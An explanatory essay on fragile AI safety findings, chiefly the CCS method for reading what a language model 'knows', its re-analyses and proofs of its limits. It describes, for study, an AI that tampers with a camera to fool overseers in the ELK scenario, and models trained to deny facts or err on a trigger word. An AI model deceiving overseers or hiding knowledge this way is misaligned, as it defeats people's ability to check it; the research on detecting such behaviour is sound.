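# Productive errors: when fragile AI safety findings lead to useful research

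## What a productive error is, and why the idea is disputed

A productive error is a published result that turns out to be wrong, or much weaker than it first looked, but still leads to useful research. The idea comes from the history of science. Scientific American's *The Right Way to Get It Wrong* gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which was wrong in nearly every way but inspired quantum mechanics. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has also had results that attracted a lot of attention and then failed to hold up. Researchers disagree about whether the time spent following them up was wasted. The answer affects what the field should fund, since money spent on checking old results can't go to new ones.

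### Terms

An invented example has all the parts of a productive error. Suppose a team reports that it can identify a chatbot's wrong answers from a pattern in the chatbot's internal numbers, with 90% accuracy on a quiz where half the answers are wrong. Six other teams follow up on the result over the next year. Four apply the pattern to medical questions, legal questions, Hindi, and a warning system for customers. A fifth repeats the original experiment and gets the same 90%. The sixth notices that the wrong answers in the quiz tend to be longer than the right ones, and it gets 89% accuracy using only word counts. When it rewrites the quiz so that the lengths match, the pattern's accuracy falls to 55%, barely better than guessing.

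The original result is a fragile finding, meaning a published result whose central claim fails or shrinks sharply when others re-run it, change the setting or add a proper comparison. The six teams' work is all follow-up, made up of four extensions, which apply the result as if it were sound, and two checks, which test whether it is. The fifth team's check passed, but a pass like this often misleads people. The founder of a team that replicates safety research warns in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* that a statistic can repeat without the effect being real.

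The field still has a quiz with matched lengths, a reason to count words first, and four records of where the pattern broke down after the finding's collapse. These have to be weighed against the value of the work the six teams would have done had the finding not drawn them away. That value depends on what each team would have done instead, not on the year's salaries. Almost nothing is lost if a team would have chased something equally doomed, but a great deal is lost if it would have built a warning system that works. Nobody will see that loss, because the work was never done. A productive error is a fragile finding whose follow-up left something that stays useful without the original claim and is worth more than the work the finding displaced.

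A fragile finding was never right about the thing it claimed, though it need not be fraudulent or even plainly false. *Principles for Meta-Science* holds that influential papers are rarely straightforwardly wrong, and that the usual problem is a claim that is true in some sense but incomplete. Fragile findings also differ from outdated ones. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. They count 44% as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains, and another 34% as weakened. One expired finding dates from 2023, when 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fabricated. Recent models rarely do this, but the finding was right about the model it described, so it is outdated rather than fragile.

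### Two positions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue at length for counting follow-up work as a loss. Their paper, *Position*, calls on machine-learning conferences to open a track for refutations. They say that flawed papers that win acceptance and prizes draw attention and money away from more careful work, waste the time of researchers who build on them, and teach everyone else that hype is rewarded. Their example of large-scale damage is deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and reward. A 2021 re-evaluation of more than 16 prominent publications, some six years old, found that many of the claimed improvements weren't improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues also think the burden falls hardest on junior researchers, who are least able to tell a solid result from a shaky one. They concede that some of their evidence is anecdotal, and they don't estimate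 what the misled researchers would have done instead.

AI safety adds time pressure. *Quality matters most when stakes are highest* reports that many of its author's colleagues in the field expect the next decade to go a long way towards deciding whether humanity gets through the century, and raises the concern that scientific standards will slip as a result. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers. If those expectations are right, the field can't make up later for a year lost now. Checking papers may also take little time or money. A researcher who posts on the discussion site LessWrong as zroe1 estimated that a junior person can establish how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. On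 those numbers, a week or so of one person's time could prevent a year of misguided extensions, which makes the extensions harder to defend.

The opposing position starts from the observation that finding out why a claim fails can teach more than the claim would have. In 1981 the physicist Nick Herbert submitted a design for sending signals faster than light. Scientific American recounts that one referee, Asher Peres, was sure the paper was wrong but couldn't find the flaw, and recommended publication for that reason. Three groups then found the flaw and, in doing so, discovered the no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state. Quantum encryption depends on this theorem. It's a wonderful example but a hand-picked one, and the same article grants that most errors are quickly forgotten.

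A less dramatic version of the argument applies to everyday research. A baseline, a simple method whose score a new method must beat before its success means anything, is informative about a task regardless of who proposed it or why. A test set with a flaw removed is as useful for evaluating the next method as it was for the last one. A negative result from a sound experiment helps other researchers avoid unpromising approaches. None of these depends on the claim that prompted them, so they remain useful even if the claim fails.

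The two sides argued in the comments under *Principles for Meta-Science*. One commenter accepted that some important safety papers don't tell the full story but doubted that replicating them would improve the field much, and asked for a single case from the past five years in which an early replication would have saved meaningful effort "on net". The founder offered an older case, a paper on adversarial training from the research group Redwood Research, whose authors had acknowledged that parts of the write-up were misleading. The founder also argued that successful replications are useful because they tell people what is safe to build on. One example is weak evidence, though the founder had a policy of not criticising papers without a full replication. The disagreement is mainly about the commenter's "on net", since both sides can agree that researchers lost time and that something useful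 came out, and still disagree about which was larger.

The tradeoff between following up on a fragile finding and checking it first may also be changing. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents working as alignment researchers developed better fixes for a set of ten known model failures than 28 experienced researchers did in up to eight hours each. If agents take over more of the follow-up, a fragile finding will waste less human time, but an early check will also take less work, so researchers will have less reason to skip it.

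### The thesis and its neighbours

Some AI safety findings draw much follow-up research and then prove fragile. The disputed thesis is that this research often leaves methods, baselines or negative results that stay useful without the original claim and outweigh the harm from misdirected effort. On this view, people who write off all the follow-up as lost time overstate the loss. The opposing view is that such contributions are few or would have been made anyway, and that the work the follow-up displaced was usually worth more.

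This thesis is easily confused with the weaker claim that some good came of the error. The weaker claim is almost always true, because a dozen competent people who work on anything for a year will leave behind some usable code and a few lessons. Those results don't show what else the same people could have done. The thesis also doesn't require the stronger claim that errors do no harm. It allows that particular extensions were pure waste. It is also compatible with wanting much earlier checks, because a finding can be productive on balance and still waste effort that an earlier check would have saved.

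It would count against the thesis if nobody used what a fragile finding left behind, if other researchers already had it, or if the work researchers would otherwise have done was worth more. The thesis also includes the word "often", so one good case isn't enough to support it. One case shows that productive errors happen in AI safety, but not how common they are.

### Why ask what a model knows

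The best-documented AI safety case concerns contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method for finding what a language model "knows" without labelled answers. People wanted such a method because a model may not give a true answer when asked directly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains why on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Language models learn to continue human text, and humans often write false things, so the most likely continuation isn't always true. Later training on human ratings can make this worse, since it rewards the answers that raters like.

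*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard illustration. An AI system controls a building that protects a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show if a proposed plan is carried out. The system then picks plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce footage just as reassuring as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some form have computed that the swap or tampering takes place, but people can't see this from the footage.

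The natural remedy is to train an add-on, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People can supply correct answers only for simple situations that they fully understand, so the training data consist of those. Two different kinds of reporter would score perfectly on these data. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. They differ only where the footage would fool a person, which is where the reporter is needed, so more simple training examples can't separate them. A method that needs no human answers looked like a possible way around this problem, which helps explain the reception CCS got a year later.

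Later evidence suggests that the gap between what a model computes and what it outputs is real. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. It compares scores computed from three models' internals with scores computed from their output probabilities, on about 1,700 questions. The internal scores did better by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the internal scoring method was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the output scoring was not.

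Other researchers have deliberately created a gap between what a model knows and what it says. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and could usually still recover the correct answer from the middle of the network. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying it. Their most effective way of eliciting the fact was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, without using its internals. Reading a model's internals is therefore only one of several ways to uncover hidden knowledge.

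### Probes, baselines and scores

The internals in question are activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. At each layer of the network, every word or piece of a word has its own list of them, often thousands long. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off such a list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

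p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe for truth in the ordinary way, a researcher runs statements known to be true or false through the model, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. This does not change the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the technique under this name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

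Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) traces how they went from research tools to parts of deployed systems. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes, which were more elaborate than linear ones, roughly matched prompted Gemini models at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A mistaken belief about what probes detect can therefore now affect deployed systems as well as research.

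A successful probe shows that some information is present in an easily readable form. It does not show that the model uses the information, or that the probe has found truth rather than something that happens to accompany truth in the data, like answer length in the invented quiz. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. The same kind of probe reached 37.2% on the network before training, when its weights were still random. The probe's 98.3% is still impressive against that baseline, but it suggests less hidden knowledge than the comparison with 11.1%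 does.

Two scores recur in this literature, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right. It depends on the cutoff between "true" and "false" and on the mix of cases. If 90% of the statements are true, a classifier that always answers "true" has 90% accuracy. AUROC depends on neither, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A probe that gives two true statements scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and two false ones 0.2 and 0.1, has an AUROC of 1.0, but with the cutoff at 0.5 it would call all four false and its accuracy would be 50%.

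### Evidence that bears on the thesis

Re-analysis, or running the original method again with the missing comparisons added, can establish that a finding was fragile and how much of it still holds. It doesn't show whether the follow-up research was useful. Controlled tests and mathematical proof reveal more about the cause of the failure. A researcher can plant an irrelevant feature in the data to see whether the method picks it up, or derive what the method's training objective rewards. A cause found this way may apply to many methods besides the one that failed.

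Tracing who still uses a finding's baselines, test sets and code can show whether they stayed useful. Citation counts alone are a poor guide because they don't separate the different reasons for citing a paper. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the 2022 probing result as evidence that models often hold knowledge before they reliably express it, but a count does not separate this citation from those in papers that use CCS only as a method to beat.

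How much effort a finding misdirected is the hardest thing to measure, because it depends on what would have happened if nobody had published the finding. The people involved are the most direct source on what they would otherwise have done, though memory is unreliable and people are often reluctant to say they wasted a year. Publication dates make it easier to establish which paper contained a lesson first. If an earlier paper already contained it, the follow-up deserves credit for spreading the lesson but not for discovering it.

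Case histories can show whether the same pattern occurs in other parts of machine learning, but people tend to remember the cases that ended well. Citation studies cover hundreds or thousands of papers, so they come closest to testing whether fragile findings often lead to useful research. They can measure how long researchers keep building on a failed result, but not what those researchers would have built instead.

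## Re-analysis: the original probing result and what re-running it showed

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced CCS, a way to train a linear probe on yes-no questions without an answer key. The paper was a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2023. The method relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Burns and colleagues thought that few other properties a model represents would obey this rule, so a probe whose outputs obey it across hundreds of questions might be detecting truth, or something close to it.

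### How CCS works

A researcher writes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to form a contrast pair. For a film review, the endings might be "Positive" and "Negative". The researcher runs the model on each text separately and records its activations at the last word, usually from the last layer. These activations are labelled h⁺ for the "Yes" text and h⁻ for the "No" text.

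The two halves of each pair differ in their final word and in whether they are true. The difference in wording is more obvious, so a search for contrasts could easily find that instead of truth. Burns and colleagues try to remove the wording difference by normalising the "Yes" halves and the "No" halves separately. Within each group, they subtract the average activation from each half's activations and divide by the group's spread. This should remove whatever all texts ending in "Yes" have in common, and likewise for "No". They describe the subtraction as important for the method to work at all, and the division as less essential.

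The same linear probe then turns h⁺ and h⁻ into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that each half is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5, so Burns and colleagues add a confidence term, the square of the smaller probability, which is low only if the probe gives at least one statement in the pair a probability near 0.

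Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 for both halves, the loss would be 0.25. To get an answer, the researcher averages the two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the probe's answer is "Yes".

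Swapping the numbers, so that p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the average to 0.15 and the answer to "No". A probe that gets every question right therefore has the same loss as one with its outputs swapped, which gets every question wrong. Training sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "Yes" and which is "No". Burns and colleagues settled this by scoring both assignments against the correct answers in the test set and keeping the better one. They also sketched a way to do it without labels, though they didn't use it in their evaluation. If two statements land in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it lands in is the false one.

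### The reported results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets that cover sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and similar tasks. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, with equal numbers of each answer, and trained on 60% of them. Each question appeared in about nine wordings. They mainly compared their method with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without examples. They adjusted the zero-shot answers so that each model chose each option half the time, which raised zero-shot accuracy by about 5 points.

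CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and zero-shot prompting 67.2%. Accuracy also varied less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1, so CCS roughly halved prompt sensitivity. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The 4-point average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Asked directly (%) | CCS (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 |
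| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 |
| T0 (not in the average) | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. That's a fair reason, but the average described as "across 6 models" therefore covers only five. T5 accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain, and without it the average gain is under 2 points. But T5 is the kind of model the method was meant for, since its direct answers were only a little better than guessing while its activations contained a good deal more information about the correct answers.

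Burns was more cautious in a companion post for alignment researchers, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* (2022). There, Burns listed things the paper does not show, including that current models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that CCS can separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say, and that it can catch a model in a deliberate lie. Burns's main positive claim was that the method works at all. Before the experiments, Burns had not been sure that anyone could sort true from false using unlabelled activations "better than random chance".

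### Early doubts about normalisation and robustness

That same December, a blogger questioned whether normalisation removes what it is supposed to. Suppose one activation is +1 when the text ends in "Yes" and −1 when it ends in "No", except that it flips in 5% of cases. Its average is 0.9 over the "Yes" halves and −0.9 over the "No" halves. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.1 in most "Yes" halves and −1.9 in the rest, and −0.1 in most "No" halves and 1.9 in the rest. The sign still matches the last word 95% of the time. A probe could put a large weight on this activation and produce confident, mostly consistent answers unrelated to truth.

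Burns replied by email that in practice the method seemed to work and did not seem to find odd features of this kind. The accuracy figures give this some support. Each answer is correct for half of the questions in each dataset, so a probe that only read the last word would score about 50%, well below the CCS average. But an average can hide failures, and Burns's companion post acknowledged that CCS still occasionally performed at chance. In January 2024, a researcher reviewing the work in a comment under that post cited later experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann, which suggest that normalisation sometimes fails to remove the label.

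The blogger's other main target was the robustness test, the closest the paper comes to studying a model whose output differs from what it internally represents as true. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would continue to answer badly. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But direct accuracy barely fell in the other five models. T5 had the largest drop, at 2.8 points, and GPT-J gained 3.2. Because the prompts misled only one of the six models, the results for the other five don't show whether CCS withstands misleading prompts.

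Even for UnifiedQA, CCS held up only on the activations of the encoder, which reads the input. On those of the decoder, which writes the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues also found that putting correct answers before the question had much the same effect as putting absurd ones there. The drop may therefore have come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

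### The random-probe baseline

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, re-ran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. Roger reported major bugs in the released code and worked from a modified copy. One result favoured the original paper, as a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each. CCS was therefore finding something the tasks share rather than a different quirk in each dataset.

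Roger then measured the accuracy of CCS probes with their initial random weights, before any training, a comparison missing from the paper. On some of the easy datasets, these probes averaged 75%.

Random probes average above the 50% expected from guessing partly because of how Burns and colleagues chose the sign. In these models, the activations for true and false answers lie far enough apart that a random direction often separates them to some extent. Whether the true answers end up on the high side or the low side is luck, so a random probe is as likely to be 25% accurate as 75% accurate. They scored both readings on the test labels and kept the better one, which turns 25% into 75%. No probe can then score below 50%, so the average of many random probes must be higher.

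Choosing the better sign wouldn't be enough by itself to produce 75% accuracy. If the activations held no relevant information, a random probe's answers would be coin flips, and the better of its two readings would average about 52% on a test set of 400 questions. Reaching 75% requires activations in which truth, or something correlated with it in these datasets, is very easy to find. Burns made this point in a reply to Roger's post, calling the result extra evidence that accurate directions can be quite prominent.

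Burns agreed that future work should compare against random probes but disputed Roger's statement that CCS beat them "not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions and these datasets were the easiest ones.

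The arithmetic is right, and training clearly adds something. But the original paper's implied baseline for CCS was chance. A probe with 95% accuracy is 45 points above the 50% expected by chance, and on these datasets a random probe gets 25 of those points without training. People should therefore credit less of the success to the method, even if the final accuracy stays the same.

The choice of sign also affects the comparison with zero-shot prompting, which got no such help from the test labels and could score below chance. The January 2024 review called this an unfair advantage for CCS. Its author believed that a fairer comparison would lower the headline numbers significantly but that the results would broadly hold, though the author was relying on collaborators' word and had not re-run the code. One bit per test set is very little supervision, but it is still some, and the paper repeatedly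 describes the method as using none.

Researchers haven't settled on a single way to handle this. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated answers, sets the sign with training labels, which at least avoids using the test answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the better of the two readings, as Burns and colleagues did. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the direction with the better score, but it includes random probes for comparison, which show how much that choice raises the score.

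### Accurate answers from inconsistent probabilities

If CCS finds truth by finding consistency, its probabilities should stay consistent on questions it hasn't seen. Roger checked this by computing the CCS loss on test questions and comparing it with the loss of a probe that ignores its input and gives every text the same probability p. With p⁺ = p⁻ = p, the loss becomes

p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1

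The slope of this curve is 10p − 4, which is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. (The footnote in Roger's post misprints the second term as (2p² − 1)², which would give 0.62 at p = 0.4.) Any probe that has learned to be consistent and confident should have a loss well below 0.2, but the trained CCS probes sometimes had losses above 0.2 on test questions.

They were still accurate, because the final answer depends only on which half of the pair gets the higher probability. Take a pair with p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.9, where the right answer is "Yes". The probe rates both "Yes" and "No" as very likely to be correct, and its loss is 0.79 + 0.81 = 1.6, eight times that of the constant guess. But the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.545, which is above 0.5, so the probe correctly answers "Yes". Roger found that the probes often gave contradictory probabilities like these. A figure at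 the front of the paper had suggested otherwise, with probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, but it showed the training data, which the paper did not mention. Burns acknowledged the omission and corrected it.

Burns didn't think the test loss mattered much. His view was that CCS sorts examples into two groups, and that someone who wants answers to superhuman questions can always include those questions in the training data, since no labels are needed. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a sorting tool. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the probe had found a property with the logical structure of truth, which was why people expected the groups to be "true" and "false". If the probe's answers to new questions contradict each other, the property it found doesn't have that structure, even if the probe scores well.

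Roger also found that adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer sometimes made CCS on GPT-J's last layer much less accurate. A probe trained with labels did as well as before, so the activations still contained the information that CCS failed to find. CCS was much less sensitive to the added text when it used activations from eight layers earlier.

### Twenty probes at right angles

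Burns's plan for more capable models, set out in the companion post, depended on the models representing only a few things that behave like truth. A superhuman model might represent what is true, what a human would say is true, and perhaps one or two others. CCS would find them all, and a few extra bits of information (Burns guessed one to three) would identify the right one.

Roger tested this with a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose, which trains a series of CCS probes, each with weights at right angles to those of every earlier probe. For probes trained on all the datasets together, accuracy on UnifiedQA fell from 92% to 91% after the first round and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates. Because mixtures of good candidates are often good too, choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits.

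Burns answered that probes at right angles can still give the same answers, and that the number of functionally different probes is what matters. For example, suppose a model has two activations that both equal 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. A probe that reads only the first activation is at right angles to one that reads only the second, but the two always give the same answer. Roger's own data fit this explanation. Removing a single direction, the line from the average false statement to the average true one, lowered both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy, which Burns took as a sign that there is really only one truth-like feature.

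Burns has the stronger argument on the narrow question. Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate on the same questions must agree on at least 83% of them, so they can't be detecting very different things there. But these are questions that people can answer. The plan needs there to be few candidates on questions where the truth differs from a human's opinion, and these datasets contain no such questions. Roger's experiment does show that CCS finds one usable direction among many, and that removing it leaves most of the information in place. Burns agreed that this makes plain CCS unsuitable for experiments that try to delete a model's knowledge of the truth.

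### What the loss function contributes

In May 2023 Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's accuracy, rather than the consistency rule, which many readers had credited. The January 2024 review reaches the same conclusion. The original paper already contained the evidence. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data varies most. They subtracted the normalised h⁻ from h⁺ for every pair, ran PCA on the differences, and classified each question by which side of zero it fell on. This averaged 69.2% accuracy, or 97% of the CCS figure. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the data forms two separate clusters, averaged 69.8%, or 98% of the CCS figure.

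Those percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because random guessing gets 50%. CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 4 points, while PCA beats it by 2. PCA is also more sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points against 3.2 for CCS. On T0, which the average leaves out, PCA reached 58.9% and CCS 77.6%. T0's earlier exposure to the datasets is a reason not to compare CCS with that model's direct answers, but it's not obviously a reason to ignore the comparison between CCS and PCA. The CCS loss function does seem to help somewhat, but unsupervised probing is possible without it.

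PCA does so well because it rewards nearly the same things. If X is the score a direction gives to the "Yes" half and Y the score it gives to the "No" half, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the total when the two halves of a pair get opposite scores, which corresponds to consistency. A pair scored 1 and −1 has a difference of 2, while a pair scored 1 and 1 has a difference of 0. PCA therefore favours confident, opposite scores even though no one wrote a rule of logic into it. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) reports a similar result using a different loss. At one setting, this loss produces a probe with almost the same weights as CCS, and at a better setting the probe seems to be slightly more accurate.

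Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested which term of the loss matters more by removing each in turn. They trained probes on Llama 2, a later model, using five datasets on which CCS does well and a slightly modified confidence term. With both terms, accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%. Without the consistency term it was still 81% to 100%, but without the confidence term it fell to between 60% and 70%. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, was therefore less important. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence term to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but it also turned out to push the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which are the directions PCA is designed to find.

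The same experiments show that Emmons's point about PCA as a substitute for CCS holds in the original paper's setting, but not in every setting where people might use CCS. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the answer word, as Burns and colleagues had, PCA matched CCS to within about a point on most datasets. When they took activations at the full stop that follows, PCA dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scored 92% or more. In each case there was still an accurate direction, but it was the second or fourth largest source of variation, and the standard method uses only the largest.

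### What survived

Roger reproduced the high accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA, and Schouten and Bloem did so on five of nine datasets with a model newer than Burns and colleagues' paper. It also remains true that one probe works across quite different tasks, and that a model's activations can support better answers than the model gives, most clearly for T5. Burns's modest claim that true and false statements can be sorted without training labels has held up well, although results from random probes show that this was easier than it had seemed.

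The original explanation for CCS's accuracy turned out to be wrong. Consistency under negation contributes little to the accuracy, and the probes often violate it on new questions. The direction CCS finds isn't unique, the evaluation wasn't entirely free of labels, and the evidence that CCS withstands misleading prompts comes from one model. The averages also hide large variation in performance. On one of Schouten and Bloem's datasets, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the random starting weights. The January 2024 review concluded that plain CCS doesn't look like a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge, but credited the paper with bringing the problem to a much wider audience. CCS is a fragile finding by the definition used here because its central claim, about discovering knowledge, weakened far more than its scores did.

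Much of this took little work to find out. The paper included the PCA results, the choice of sign and the model-by-model robustness figures from the start, and the random-probe test takes less work than the original experiment. The January 2024 reviewer spent about eight hours, a little under zroe1's estimate for judging how solid a paper is, but could draw on a year of other people's experiments.

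In one of the ten original datasets, COPA, Schouten and Bloem identified a property that stands out more than truth. COPA asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third, and CCS usually does no better than chance on it with Llama 2. The strongest contrast in the activations tracked whether the proposed answer describes something pleasant or unpleasant. The second strongest contrast predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

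## Controlled tests and a proof: why the method finds whatever stands out

The COPA result fits the idea that CCS finds whatever contrast stands out most in the activations, whether or not that contrast is truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed this account in December 2023, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other way of sorting the questions, then planted irrelevant features in the data to see whether CCS would pick them up. In a short talk with the same title, Varma (2024) recalled that the team was optimistic about the method at first and changed its mind after finding examples where CCS did much worse than expected.

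### Every labelling has a perfect probe

Take any rule h that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each question. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" half of each pair and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" half. Substituting these values into the CCS loss, and into the formula for the probe's answer, gives the proof:

consistency term: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence term: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

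answer: (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)) / 2 = (h + h) / 2 = h

The loss is zero, which is the lowest possible value, and the probe's answers are exactly h. The proof never uses any connection between h and truth. For example, h could come from tossing a coin for each question, with heads as 1:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
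| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is seven an even number? | No | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is ice frozen water? | Yes | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe gets two of the four questions right and has a perfect loss. There are 16 ways to label four questions with ones and zeros, and every one of them has a probe with zero loss. Only one of the 16 matches the correct answers. (A real probe can get as close to zero loss as it likes but can't reach it, because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1.)

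Theorem 2 extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe can be turned into one that matches any labelling on every question and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the label, the new probe uses one minus each of the original probabilities. For instance, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the gap between p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ at 0.1.

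Farquhar and colleagues proved Theorem 2 for a slightly corrected loss, because the original confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, and they saw no reason for that preference. The original loss also has the weakness they proved, since exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ on any one question reverses the answer to that question and leaves the loss unchanged.

### What the theorems leave open

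As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the theorems show only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given labelling, and even if it can, training may not find it. The first limit is weak on the training questions alone. Llama-2-13B, for example, has 5,120 activations per layer, which is enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred contrast pairs. But fitting random labels on those pairs doesn't help a probe predict random labels on new ones. To work on new questions, a probe has to rely on something the activations already contain.

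Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features represented by a model would be as consistent as truth. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it is about every conceivable labelling rather than the features a model actually has, but it does undermine the inference from a low loss to the discovery of truth. Many probes have a low loss, and which one training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. In a companion post, Farquhar and colleagues argued that the burden of proof falls on anyone who expects these factors to favour truth. That is reasonable, but only experiments can show what CCS finds in practice.

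### Planting random words

The experiments used three of the original datasets: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ questions about a passage, and DBpedia texts to sort by topic. The three models were T5-11B, which the original paper had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. For each setting, Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They reported all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the probe with the lowest loss. The comparison methods included PCA and k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts data into clusters.

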